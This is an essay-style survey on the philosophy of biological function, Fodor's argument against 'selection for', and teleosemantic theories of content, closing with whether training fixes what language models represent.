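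These methods can miss functional DNA. Different sequences can do the same job, and some DNA may matter only as a spacer of the right length. Comparisons between distant species also overlook recent changes, and the ENCODE Project Consortium found signs that selection is preserving some DNA that only primates have. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, add that the estimates are partly circular. To decide what counts as slow change, researchers need a baseline of DNA that does nothing, and they have used the remains of transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in the genome. If some of those remains are functional, the baseline rate of change is too low, and so is the estimate of how much DNA selection preserves.

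In 2017 Graur calculated that at most 25 per cent of the human genome can be functional, and probably much less. If more of the genome has to stay unchanged, each child inherits more harmful mutations, and parents must have more children for enough of them to survive. DNA could still be useful through its bulk, which may affect the size of cells, but ENCODE's experiments didn't test for that.

ENCODE's researchers have since become more careful about claiming function. Doolittle and Brunet report that in 2014 Manolis Kellis and others recognised a gap between their methods of detecting function and the word's evolutionary meaning, and recommended combining several kinds of evidence. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) narrows the project's definition to biochemical activities "with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation", which is closer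 to Cummins's idea of function. *Perspectives on ENCODE*, from the same year, describes nearly a million regulatory elements in human DNA as candidates that "may serve functional roles".

The 80 per cent figure therefore measures biochemical activity, not how much DNA is there because it benefits people. How much of the remaining DNA affects fitness is still an open question, and researchers still have to say which question they are answering. *Estimating the prevalence of functional exonic splice regulatory information* (2017) does so for splicing, the process in which cells cut and rejoin RNA. It counts a site as functional only if disrupting it lowers fitness enough for selection to act, and notes that one could instead count every site where a mutation disrupts splicing. Doolittle (2018), in *We simply cannot go on being so vague about ‘function’*, again urged researchers to be specific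 after another group published a catalogue of human genes that labelled 116,156 new RNA transcripts functional and over 30 million others non-functional.

The selected-effects account doesn't settle the number either, until one decides whose benefit counts. About half of human DNA comes from transposable elements, many of which spread because they were good at getting themselves copied. Doolittle and Brunet say these elements have functions for themselves, not for us. Millikan's definition, taken literally, could give an element that can still copy itself the function of doing so, but Neander's would rule this out, as it does for the segregation distorter in fruit flies. But most of the copies in human DNA are now inert, so on a modern history theory they would have lost any function they once had.

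### Systems that maintain themselves or pursue goals

Some philosophers keep Cummins's idea that a function is a contribution to a larger system, but restrict which systems count. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed an organisational account. On such accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a part has the function of doing F if doing F helps to maintain the complex organisation of the system, and this in turn helps to keep the part in existence. The heart, for example, pumps blood to the whole body, including its own muscle, which would die without it. This condition doesn't require an evolutionary history, so Swampman's heart has a function as soon as it is keeping him alive.

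The rain cloud doesn't qualify, since watering crops doesn't help keep the cloud in existence. The leak in Boorse's hose keeps itself going, but it doesn't maintain a complex system that in turn maintains it. Requiring the system to be complex excludes cases like a candle flame, which sustains itself by melting the wax that feeds it. Hardly anyone would say that the flame's heat has a function in the way that a heartbeat does.

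Heart sounds are a harder case for the organisational account. Harry Frankfurt and Brian Poole pointed out, against an earlier theory, that the sounds contribute to health because doctors use them in diagnosis. A murmur that leads to timely surgery helps to preserve the body, and therefore the heart. A defender of the account could deny that the murmur has a function by saying that the surgeon isn't part of the self-maintaining system. That is plausible, but it makes a part's functions depend on where one draws the system's boundary.

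Reproduction is a bigger problem. Cummins mentions that using the sex organs kills the animal in some species, including certain salmon. These organs can hardly get their function from keeping that animal alive. Defenders can treat a parent and its offspring as stages of one system that maintains itself across generations. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez object that this turns the account back into Wright's, since a salmon's sex organs would then have their function because earlier salmon reproduced. The objection seems right about salmon, but it is weaker for the heart, which depends from minute to minute on the blood it pumps.

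Boorse, by contrast, limits functions to contributions to a system's goals, which he defines by behaviour, in the tradition of Rosenblueth and colleagues. In physiology the relevant goals are survival and reproduction, so his account handles the salmon case. A part's normal function is the contribution it typically makes to these goals in members of the species of the same sex and a similar age. We can therefore say that a diseased heart malfunctions, because it contributes less than is typical, without knowing how hearts evolved.

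Cummins had argued that theories of this kind face a dilemma. If a part's function is to help the system perform the system's function, the theory has to explain where that function comes from, and so on without end. If the theory just lists survival as the effect that counts, it doesn't explain why contributions to survival count as functions. Boorse can reply that a goal defined by behaviour isn't another function and applies to more than survival. But he then faces the difficulties of the behavioural theory, such as Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole.

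Relying on what is typical also has odd results. If a virus permanently weakened every human heart, weak hearts would become typical and would no longer count as malfunctioning. Millikan's example of mating displays raises the opposite problem, since a typical display may fail to attract a mate. Boorse could average over a much longer period that includes the time before the virus, but his standard would then depend partly on the past.

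### More than one notion of function

Many philosophers conclude that biology needs at least two notions of function, one to explain why traits are there and another to explain how they contribute to what organisms can do. Millikan treats Cummins's notion as apparently useful in biology alongside her own. She classes exaptations, which are useful traits that selection shaped for some other use or didn't shape at all, as a variety of Cummins's functions.

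Ron Amundson and George Lauder give a practical reason to keep the causal-role notion. Palaeontologists usually can't find out what selection favoured in an extinct animal, but they can study a fossil jaw and work out how it moved. So some biologists can't rely on evolutionary history, though others can. Paul Griffiths and Philip Kitcher have tried to unify the two notions by treating the organism's fitness as the capacity that functions help to explain. A selected-effects function is then roughly a causal role that a trait played in the fitness of an organism's ancestors. This proposal is attractive, but it leaves out causal roles unrelated to fitness, including the heart's role in the stethoscope example.

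Doolittle and Brunet describe a case that they think selected-effects accounts can't handle. Suppose a gene's product happens to neutralise a poison that no other gene yet makes. Later, a second gene begins to make the poison. Losing the first gene would now harm the organism, so selection preserves it, although the gene didn't spread because of this effect. Neander's definition at first seems to exclude the gene. But in Godfrey-Smith's theory, a trait's function depends only on why selection has maintained it recently, so the gene can have the function of neutralising the poison.

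The accounts differ on whether a part of a thermostat that came together by accident can have a function. The thermostat's metal strip bends as the room warms and switches off the heater. On the selected-effects account, the strip has no function because it has no history of copying or selection. It also has none on the organisational account, because a room at the right temperature does nothing to keep the strip in existence. For Boorse, the strip does have a function if the device is goal-directed, because the bending helps to hold the temperature steady. For Cummins, the bending need only help to explain something the device can do. Even if the strip has a function on these last two accounts, it does not follow that the thermostat as a whole has one. Cummins says that even an organism has a function only relative to an analysis of something that contains it, such as a hive or an ecosystem.

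## Can selection favour one property over another that always comes with it?

On the selected-effects account, hearts are for pumping because selection preserved earlier hearts for their pumping. But those hearts also thumped. If the animals with pumping hearts were the same animals as those with thumping hearts, both groups left the same number of offspring. So what makes it true that selection favoured the pumping rather than the thumping?

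The philosopher Elliott Sober answers with a toy, which he first described in 1984 and returned to in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010). The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs with gaps between them. The top disc has large holes, and the holes get smaller with each disc down. The cylinder also holds balls of three sizes. The largest are red, the medium ones are yellow and the smallest are green. If someone gathers the balls at the top and shakes the toy, the red balls stay there, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom.

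Suppose that reaching the bottom counts as success. The successful balls are small, and they are also green, so there is selection *of* small balls and selection *of* green balls. But only a ball's size affects whether it fits through a hole. There is therefore selection *for* being small, and none for being green. For organisms, Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines the two terms roughly as follows:

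- There is selection of a trait if individuals with the trait have a higher average fitness than individuals without it.
- There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms in that population to survive and reproduce better.

Biologists routinely distinguish the traits that selection favours from those that merely accompany them. A single gene can affect two traits, and genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. Either way, a useless or even harmful trait can spread because it accompanies a useful one.

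### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought that the theory of natural selection had no right to this distinction. He set out his argument in *Against Darwinism* (2008) and developed it with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Neither of them doubts that species evolved from common ancestors. They doubt that natural selection explains how organisms came to have their traits. The argument goes roughly like this:

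1. To explain an organism's traits by natural selection, one has to know which traits there was selection for.
2. There can be selection for one trait and not for another, even if exactly the same organisms have both.
3. The difference depends on what would have happened if the two traits had come apart, for example if some hearts had pumped in silence.
4. Only two things could settle what would have happened: the intentions of whoever does the selecting, or laws about which traits succeed.
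5. Natural selection has no mind, so it has no intentions.
6. There are no laws about which traits succeed, because a trait's success depends too much on the circumstances.
7. Therefore natural selection can't explain why organisms have the traits they do.

For Fodor, a mind can determine which of two linked properties is selected for. His example is a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots. She is still selecting for price and not for roots, because she has price in mind and may know nothing about the roots.

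The second step relies on intensionality. In an intensional sentence, replacing one term with another for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Bob may think that the morning star is bright without thinking that the evening star is, although both are Venus. Sentences about beliefs and intentions are the standard examples, and sentences about what was "selected for" behave the same way. This is partly why Fodor suspected biologists of tacitly assuming a mind, under names like Mother Nature.

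As for laws, Fodor points out that being big is good for some animals and bad for others, and that a green coat helps only against a green background. He compares this with getting rich. Somebody could explain how Genghis Khan and Andrew Carnegie each got rich, but there is unlikely to be a general theory of getting rich. He thinks good evolutionary explanations are like the explanation that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because his cavalry couldn't charge through the mud, which can be true even if there are no laws about mud and battles.

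### Does it take a mind or a law?

Most of the replies deny the fourth step, that only a mind or a law could settle which trait mattered. Godfrey-Smith, in *It Got Eaten* (2010), imagines animals whose outer colour makes them easy for predators to see. The process that produces this colour also gives some internal part a distinctive colour, which nothing ever sees. If a predator spots one of these animals and eats it, the animal obviously died because of its outer colour and not its inner one, and nobody needs a law of evolution or a theory about Mother Nature to work that out. The same can be true of a thousand animals. If the survivors' offspring inherit their colours, both colours will change in the population, but only the outer one affected which animals survived.

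Godfrey-Smith also thinks Fodor gets the order backwards. Biologists first identify the cause by looking at what each colour does, and then they can say what would have happened to animals with other combinations of colours.

This reply seems right, and Fodor came close to conceding it. In a note on Sober's toy, which he remembers as sorting round marbles from square ones, he agrees that it sorts by shape even if all the round marbles are red. He says the structure of the mechanism makes this so, without any need for a law. But a mechanism isn't a mind either, and as Sober observes, if a mechanism can determine which property a toy sorts by, it is hard to see why mechanisms in nature can't do the same. Fodor objects that the toy involves no competition, since it would sort a single marble in the same way. That may make the toy a poor model of natural selection, but it doesn't affect whether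 the holes respond to shape or to colour.

Experiments can separate the traits too. Sober suggests muffling the sound of a heart that still pumps, or stopping the pumping while keeping the sound, and seeing how the animals fare. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two genes that always occur together, then the other, then both. It is harder to find out what happened in past populations, but Fodor's argument is not about missing evidence, since it would apply even to a population that biologists were watching today.

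The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher accused Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini of believing that, when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which of them causes reproductive success. In their reply, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini deny holding this belief, which they call "preposterous". They accept that scientists can find a cause by removing one possible cause at a time. But they argue that natural selection can't do this, because it can't run experiments or look inside an animal. It can respond only to the correlation between a trait and success, which is the same for both traits when they always occur together.

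Block and Kitcher's criticism is fair to the 2008 argument, which leaves nothing that could make a claim about selection for a trait true, but it is less fair to the later version. Still, once Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini grant that one trait causes success and the other doesn't, it is unclear what is left to argue about. They write as though natural selection were an observer who has to tell the traits apart before acting on them. Godfrey-Smith replies that selection is just organisms living, dying and reproducing. When a bird overlooks a moth because of its wings, the wings have already helped the moth survive, without anything further having to distinguish them from the traits that come with them.

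Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object that Sober and Godfrey-Smith make the theory empty. If "there was selection for pumping" just means that pumping caused success, it can't explain why pumping caused success, any more than John's being a bachelor explains why he is unmarried. They are right about that, but biologists mainly want to explain why hearts are common now, and the pumping of earlier hearts does explain that. This explanation isn't empty, because traits sometimes spread by chance and so it could have been false.

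Daniel Dennett also denies that a mind is needed. He has long argued that there can be good reasons for a trait's design that nobody ever had in mind. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, a 2007 essay in the *London Review of Books*, Fodor quotes Dennett's example of a seagull's wings, which are suited to flying through air with the density and viscosity found near the ground. One can discover this by studying wings and air, without asking what anyone intended. Fodor replied that Darwin had overplayed the analogy between artificial selection, where somebody does the selecting, and natural selection, where nobody does (quoted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, 2007). This is a reasonable warning about language, but Dennett's argument still works if a "reason" for a trait is a way in which the trait caused success in the past.

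The sixth step, that there are no laws about which traits succeed, is also doubtful. Sober's counterexample is the biologist Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Suppose a randomly mating population has 200 males and 100 females, who produce 600 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average three offspring and the females six. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, a parent who produces only daughters can expect twice as many grandchildren as a parent who produces only sons. Whenever males outnumber females in such a population, there will be selection for producing daughters.

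Some people would hesitate to call this a law because it follows mathematically from the assumptions. Sober thinks this is a problem for Fodor either way. If mathematical truths can be laws, there are laws about what selection favours. If they can't, then something other than a mind or a law can determine what would happen in imaginary populations, because Fisher's model does.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that the law of gravity is simple because it refers only to masses and distances, whereas laws of selection would have to refer to every kind of creature and environment. More than ten thousand species share Central Park alone. This is a good argument against a single law that covers every trait. But Fisher's model doesn't refer to any species, and it applies to both beetles and deer if they meet its conditions. It is limited as a reply to Fodor because it covers only one kind of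 trait, and most other kinds have no comparable model. Godfrey-Smith's appeal to ordinary causes doesn't have that limitation.

### Two senses of "selection"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "selection". Tim Lewens has argued that even Sober uses it sometimes to mean variation in fitness and sometimes to mean selection for particular properties. In the first sense, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right that selection can't favour pumping over thumping, because the same animals have both. In the second sense, there is selection for pumping and not for thumping.

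Selection in the second sense can occur without selection in the first. Suppose that dark wings hide a moth from birds, which multiplies its chance of surviving by 1.25, but also make it overheat, which multiplies the chance by 0.8. Since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, dark moths survive as often as pale ones. Fitness does not vary and neither colour tends to spread, even though being hard to see saves some moths and overheating kills others.

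Conversely, one can often predict what will spread from fitness alone. Sober gives the example of animals that interact in pairs, where some of them help their partner at a cost *c* to themselves and a benefit *b* to the partner. The helpers will probably become more common if

*r* > *c*/*b*

Here *r* measures how much more likely a helper is than a non-helper to have a helper as its partner. If 70 per cent of helpers and 30 per cent of non-helpers have a helper as a partner, then *r* is 0.4. Help that lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the partner's by 3 will tend to spread, because 0.4 is more than a third. The calculation is the same whether the help consists of sharing food or picking off parasites. So even Fodor's first step is too strong. Biologists can use a type's higher fitness to explain why it became more common than another without knowing which of its properties made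 it fitter, although they would usually like to know that too.

### What a breeder can pick out

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think that breeders don't face the problem of correlated traits. Animals bred for better wool or more milk often also have floppy ears, curly tails or piebald coats. Anyone who wants to know which of these traits the breeders were selecting for can ask them, which isn't possible in the wild because nobody there is doing the selecting.

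The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad disagrees that this makes breeding a different kind of process. In *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, he treats breeding as a special case of natural selection, in which breeders' tastes replace those of predators. He is right about what happens to the animals. As Sotala's moths illustrate, the same choices have the same result whether a breeder or a flock of birds makes them.

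But what a breeder intends can differ from what causes the breeder's choices. Suppose the moth breeder wants pale moths but works under a bad lamp and keeps picking shiny ones because they look pale. In Sober's sense, there is selection for shininess. The breeder will say the selection is for paleness, and that is truly what the breeder intends, so asking breeders doesn't always reveal which property made the difference. When birds do the selecting, a property also makes the difference, but there is no plan for the moths that it could conflict with.

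The lack of a plan matters most when several properties lie on one causal chain. Catching a dark speck may get a frog food, and the food may help it leave offspring. Godfrey-Smith's method shows that the colour of the frog's liver didn't help it reproduce, but it doesn't show whether selection was for catching dark specks or for getting food, because catching specks helped the frog reproduce by getting it food. On Sober's definition, there was selection for both.

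Fodor asked in his 2007 essay whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. The same question can be asked about dark peppered moths. Sober's definition concerns what causes success in a particular population. In a sooty wood, a moth matched the bark by being dark, so being dark did cause moths to survive there. Dark moths lost their advantage when the bark grew cleaner, but that does not show that selection was always for matching the bark and never for being dark. Matching the bark is the better description for explaining both the rise of the dark moths and their decline, but somebody studying wing pigments might have a different purpose.

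Fodor draws a different lesson from a similar case in *Against Darwinism*. Small mammals outlasted the large dinosaurs, perhaps because they were small or because they could tolerate a changing climate. In a note, he adds that their size may have been one reason they could tolerate it. He takes such cases to suggest that no laws connect an animal's size with its success. It is at least as natural to say that both properties helped, and that the real target didn't have to be only one of them.

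A breeder's intentions can single out one of two properties that always occur together. Two breeders might both raise pale moths that win prizes, one because he loves pale moths and the other because he wants the prizes. For years they choose the same moths. If the judges start to prefer dark moths, the first breeder will keep raising pale ones and the second will switch. Even if the judges never change their minds, the two breeders want different things. Developers who train an AI system on data that fit two goals equally well can likewise say which goal they meant, whatever the system learns.

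The breeder's switch to dark moths reveals a preference, but asking the same question about the wood can't. If matching the bark no longer helped moths to leave offspring, matching would stop spreading. That wouldn't show that offspring had been the real aim and camouflage only a means, because no inherited trait can go on spreading through selection unless its bearers leave more offspring than their rivals. The test would therefore give the same answer for every trait in every population.

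Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini make a related point against Sober's toy. A cook sieving flour wants what falls through, while a prospector panning for gold wants what stays behind, so whether a sieve selects for being small or for being big depends on its user. Sober agrees, and says he simply stipulated that the balls were meant to reach the bottom. He says no such choice arises in nature, because there is selection for traits that enhance survival and reproduction and not for traits that do the opposite. This settles which moths count as successful, but not whether their wings were selected for being dark, for matching the bark or for keeping birds away, since all three helped the moths survive.

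## Can a history of selection make a state be about something?

When a frog snaps at a dark speck, a state in its brain triggers the snap. That state might represent a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. Suppose a child rolls a lead pellet past the frog and the frog swallows it. If the state represents a fly or food, the frog mistook the pellet for something else, but if it represents a small, dark, moving thing, the frog saw the pellet correctly and was unlucky.

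Philosophers call what a state represents its content. According to teleosemantics, a family of theories, content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use the state. If those functions come from past selection, a process without a mind can produce states that are about things. Some of these states might be goals, since having a goal in mind, as the moth breeder does, involves representing the result one wants. An evolved animal could then have a goal that nobody gave it, which raises the question of whether that goal is to spread its genes.

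### How a brain state can be wrong

The simplest theory of content, that a state represents whatever causes it, leaves no room for error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, somebody glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Because the paper caused the state, the theory implies that the state represents paper as well as cats, so nobody has made a mistake. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent error. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the content becomes a disjunction, such as "cat or crumpled paper".

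Measuring how much information a state carries doesn't help determine what the state is about. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares a person with normal sight to one wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The person wearing the glasses reaches left for things on the right, apparently because the visual system misrepresents where those things are. But that person's visual states carry just as much information as the other's, because each position still produces a distinct state.

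Teleosemantics gets a standard of correctness from functions. Just as a diseased heart is still supposed to pump, a brain state can be supposed to correspond to something even when it doesn't. In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but he recognised that this function can be unclear. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets have then misrepresented their surroundings if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but have worked correctly if it is to indicate magnetic north. Selection favoured the magnets for both, since the bacteria reached the sediment by following the field. The main teleosemantic theories differ over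 which link in such a chain determines what a state represents.

### Fly, food or speck?

Millikan looks at the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the consumers are the other beavers, which dive for cover. In the frog, the visual system produces the state and the prey-catching system uses it. The prey-catching system exists because snapping fed earlier frogs, which happened only when there was food where they snapped. Millikan concludes that the state represents frog food, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food.

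On this theory, a representation can be false most of the time. Vervet monkeys in Kenya look up when they hear the alarm call for eagles. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, supposes that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of these calls. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up has helped monkeys only when an eagle was there. Selection could easily favour monkeys that raise many false alarms, because looking up needlessly does little harm and missing an eagle can be fatal.

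One objection is that a frog's snap needed more than food to succeed. A diseased fly or a nearby crow might have killed the frog, so perhaps the state represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan counts only conditions that vary with the representation, which excludes constant background conditions such as gravity. But it doesn't exclude infection and crows, because they vary from one snap to the next.

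Paul Pietroski raised a different problem by imagining creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb the nearest hill for a view of something red, such as the rising sun. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state represents something like "fewer snorf this way", and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would hurry towards it. Millikan accepts that her theory has this result. She argues that a state can represent something other than what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise couldn't represent food as food, because it can't see nutritional value.

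Neander instead looks at what selection favoured the producing system for responding to. On her theory, a perceptual state R represents C, and not something nearer in the causal chain, if

(a) selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and

(b) if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the nearer thing, it did so because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

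A frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. It responds to things that are small, dark and moving, and Neander takes the content to be something with those features. Clause (b) excludes the light on the frog's retina, because the system responds to the speck by responding to the light. On this theory the frog was right about the pellet, and the kimu represent red. Frogs can still make mistakes. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs.

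Neander's theory covers only perception, and it would be hard to extend. For example, no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow.

Papineau, like Millikan, holds that the consumer of a representation fixes its content. Suppose that a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and that the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve an end E. R then represents the condition that ensures that B achieves E. This content depends heavily on how one describes E. Papineau takes E to be the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to produce, which he calls the part's specific function. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, not to supply the body with oxygen, because the lungs may be at fault if the blood carries no oxygen.

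If the specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to get food into the stomach, the state represents food. This reading also covers the infected fly and the crow, because the system has done its job once the fly is in the stomach, whatever happens to the frog afterwards. But one could also say that the system's most immediate job is to catch specks, and that it has still done that job when a speck turns out to be lead. Papineau's schema would then give the same answer as Neander's theory, and the schema alone doesn't determine which description of the job to use.

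In a 2018 book, Nicholas Shea starts with the tasks a system performs. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that Shea counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of the same kind helped to stabilise the behaviour that produces it. Natural selection, learning from feedback, and the behaviour's contribution to keeping an individual alive can each stabilise behaviour. Shea calls such an outcome a task function if the system can also bring it about in a range of circumstances. A state's content then depends on which relation between the state and the world explains the system's success at its tasks. Frogs, for example, have gone on snapping at dark specks because the specks tended to be flies, or nutritious, so swallowing a pellet counts as a failure.

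### Toads and cardboard stripes

Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarises experiments, begun in his laboratory in the early 1960s, on what toads respond to. The researchers moved a black shape in a circle around a common toad, at constant speed against a white background, and counted how often the toad turned towards it. When they lengthened a stripe in its direction of movement, the toad treated it more like prey, up to a limit. When they lengthened it across that direction, the toad lost interest. The same stripe therefore attracted toads when it moved lengthwise, like a worm, but not when it moved sideways. Toads show this preference as soon as they have changed from tadpoles, before they have caught any prey.

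Ewert's group also recorded from nerve cells in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes. When a wormlike stripe entered the area that one of these cells responds to, the cell's firing rate rose steeply, and the toad began to turn shortly after the peak. When the same stripe moved sideways, the cell fired once or twice and the toad sat still. After the researchers destroyed part of a neighbouring region that normally inhibits the tectum, the cells fired in very strong bursts, and neither the cells nor the toads distinguished wormlike stripes from sideways ones. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells made toads try to catch prey that wasn't there.

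These results are good evidence that the cells help to control prey-catching. They also show that "small, dark and moving" is too crude a description for toads, which respond to an object's shape relative to its movement. On Neander's theory, the toad's state should therefore have a more complicated content than philosophers usually give the frog's. That content doesn't seem to include nutritional value. If the stripe is white and the background black, toads aim for the trailing end and usually miss.

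But the experiments don't show whether the cells represent food. All the theories are compatible with a toad snapping at cardboard. On Millikan's theory the toad has made a mistake, while on Neander's it has correctly detected a shape that often goes with food. More recordings wouldn't settle this, because the two philosophers agree about what the cells respond to and disagree about what fixes content. Ewert prefers to call the cells prey detectors rather than worm detectors, because they also respond to objects that aren't wormlike. By "prey" he means whatever toads try to catch, including cardboard, so his label doesn't support Millikan's theory.

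Neander's best argument comes from the science of vision. According to mainstream theories, the brain represents an object's visible features before it represents anything invisible about it. If we say that a toad's visual cells represent only food, we leave out the earlier step, which vision scientists are trying to explain. This is a good reason to say, as Neander does, that the cells represent visible features, but a later state, closer to the toad's decision to strike, could still represent food.

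### Could a brain state mean "spread my genes"?

A state doesn't represent fitness just because selection favoured it for raising fitness. Hunger, thirst and fear exist because they helped earlier animals spread their genes, but hearts exist for the same reason, and a heart isn't about anything.

An animal can have a biological purpose that it doesn't represent. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, takes an example from the biologists Thomas Collett and Michael Land. Male hoverflies wait in mid-air and dart after anything that might be a female, including pebbles and distant birds. Instead of turning towards a target, a male intercepts it by turning through the angle of its image from the centre of his eye, minus a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 40 degrees off centre and moving at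 300 degrees per second, he turns 40 − 30 − 180 = −170 degrees, which is 170 degrees in the opposite direction.

Millikan doubts that the male hoverfly has any inner statement of this rule. He has inherited a mechanism that spread partly because it made earlier males follow the rule and so meet females. Following the rule is therefore one of his biological purposes, even if nothing in him represents it. She also argues that some purposes must go unrepresented. If an animal had to represent every purpose it had, it would need a further purpose of using each representation correctly, which it would also have to represent, and so on without end.

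On Neander's theory, a perceptual state can't represent the future spread of an animal's genes, because descendants who don't yet exist can't cause anything in its brain. A bird's visual system might respond to the number of eggs in its nest, but the resulting state would represent eggs.

Millikan's theory is less restrictive. The frog's state still doesn't represent the spread of its genes, because the snap's success depended on there being food, and the spread of genes was a later result. Even the kimu's state, which on her theory represents something useful that no kimu can detect, is about snorf and not descendants. But one can imagine an animal with a state that varied with how many copies of its genes each possible action would leave, and a system that used this state to choose between actions. If its ancestors had succeeded because these estimates were right, the state could represent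 the spread of its genes. Such an animal would be hard to evolve, because it can taste whether it has found water but could rarely find out in time how many descendants a choice would leave.

Papineau treats a desire as a mechanism whose specific purpose is to bring about a result such as water, sex or social esteem. A desire for water has done its job once the water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach means the water does no good, so its content is water, not survival. This improves on his earlier view that a desire's content is the effect for which past selection favoured it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people may want sex without wanting babies, though the babies may be what mattered for fitness. On the newer view, a couple using contraception can completely satisfy a desire for sex. Selection might also have favoured a separate desire for children because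 it led people to have them, but its content would then be children, not genes.

On Shea's theory, a state represents whatever it has to match for the frog to succeed at its task, which needn't be the task itself. Natural selection stabilises behaviour that spreads genes, so one could perhaps describe the frog's overall task as leaving descendants. Even then, the frog's brain states would represent prey, since it leaves descendants partly because those states match the presence of prey.

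Human beings, however, can think about genes. A man who has studied biology might donate sperm because he wants to pass on as many copies of his genes as possible to the next generation. His desire can have that content even if selection never favoured it, because he can build it from concepts he has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a desire that probably nobody has ever had, to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars while wearing two carrots for horns. Papineau's earlier view had trouble explaining such desires, because a new desire has no history of selection. Theories on which complex thoughts are built from simpler ones can explain them. So an evolved creature can have the goal of spreading its genes, but it may acquire that goal by learning biology rather than through natural selection.

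### Can training fix what a language model represents?

Large language models have no evolutionary ancestors, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that their training is a form of artificial selection, in which weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist. The function of a configuration of weights would then depend on its role in lowering the loss. The comparison with breeding is loose, because gradient descent calculates changes to a single set of weights instead of keeping the best of many variants. Shea's theory avoids this problem because it counts learning from feedback as a stabilising process in its own right. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that Shea even allows Swampman's states to acquire content once he has learned from his surroundings, so a language model's lack of evolutionary history may not matter.

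Landau and Keren mainly criticise a stronger claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Its proponents found that as AI models become larger and more capable, the patterns of activity inside them become more alike, meaning that different models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. They suggested that the models are converging on one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that similarity between patterns doesn't show what the patterns are about, for the same reason that correlation alone can't. They also cite later work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that many of the similarities disappeared after they corrected for the extra chance matches that larger models produce.

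Williams uses a language model's training history to decide what would count as success for it. Developers first train most language models to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Suppose Poland's capital officially moves from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it, and a model that nobody has retrained still gives the capital as "Warsaw". That answer is still good if the model's task is to produce likely text, because people still write "Warsaw", but it is wrong if the task is to give the correct capital.

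Developers then train many models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Williams argues that this can give a model the task of answering truthfully, because people mark answers down for being false. That is plausible when the raters know the facts, but raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw" too. The training responds to the truth only through what raters believe, much as the frog's eyes respond to food only through the look of a speck. Williams's method therefore leaves some doubt about whether the model's task is to be right or to win approval.

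A standard of success also doesn't determine what a model's internal states represent. Williams discusses an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who identified activity inside two language models that corresponded to the latitude and longitude of cities. When they pushed this activity away from a city's real position, the models became worse at naming the city's country. This suggests the models use something like a map. But Chen and colleagues had chosen models trained only to fill in text, so on Williams's view they should have measured whether the models became worse at producing likely words, not correct ones. They also didn't test whether the activity instead matches patterns in how people write about cities.

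Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, makes the more general objection that teleosemantics can't explain how any system first came to have representations. The theory explains what a state represents by how other parts of the system use it, and Wu argues that a system that uses its states in this way is already organised to use representations. Wu accepts that natural selection itself requires no representation, and that the theory may still explain which content a state has once the system is in place.

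Papineau's view suggests a reply. For him, using a state as a sign of something means acting in a way that suits that thing, and acting requires no earlier representation. The first users could have been as simple as bacteria that swim wherever their magnets point. Whether this is enough depends on what one requires of a representation. Wu requires that the system's own organisation register its errors as failures, so that they aren't just mismatches to an observer. By that standard, even a frog that swallows a pellet may not have misrepresented anything, unless something in the frog registers the failure.

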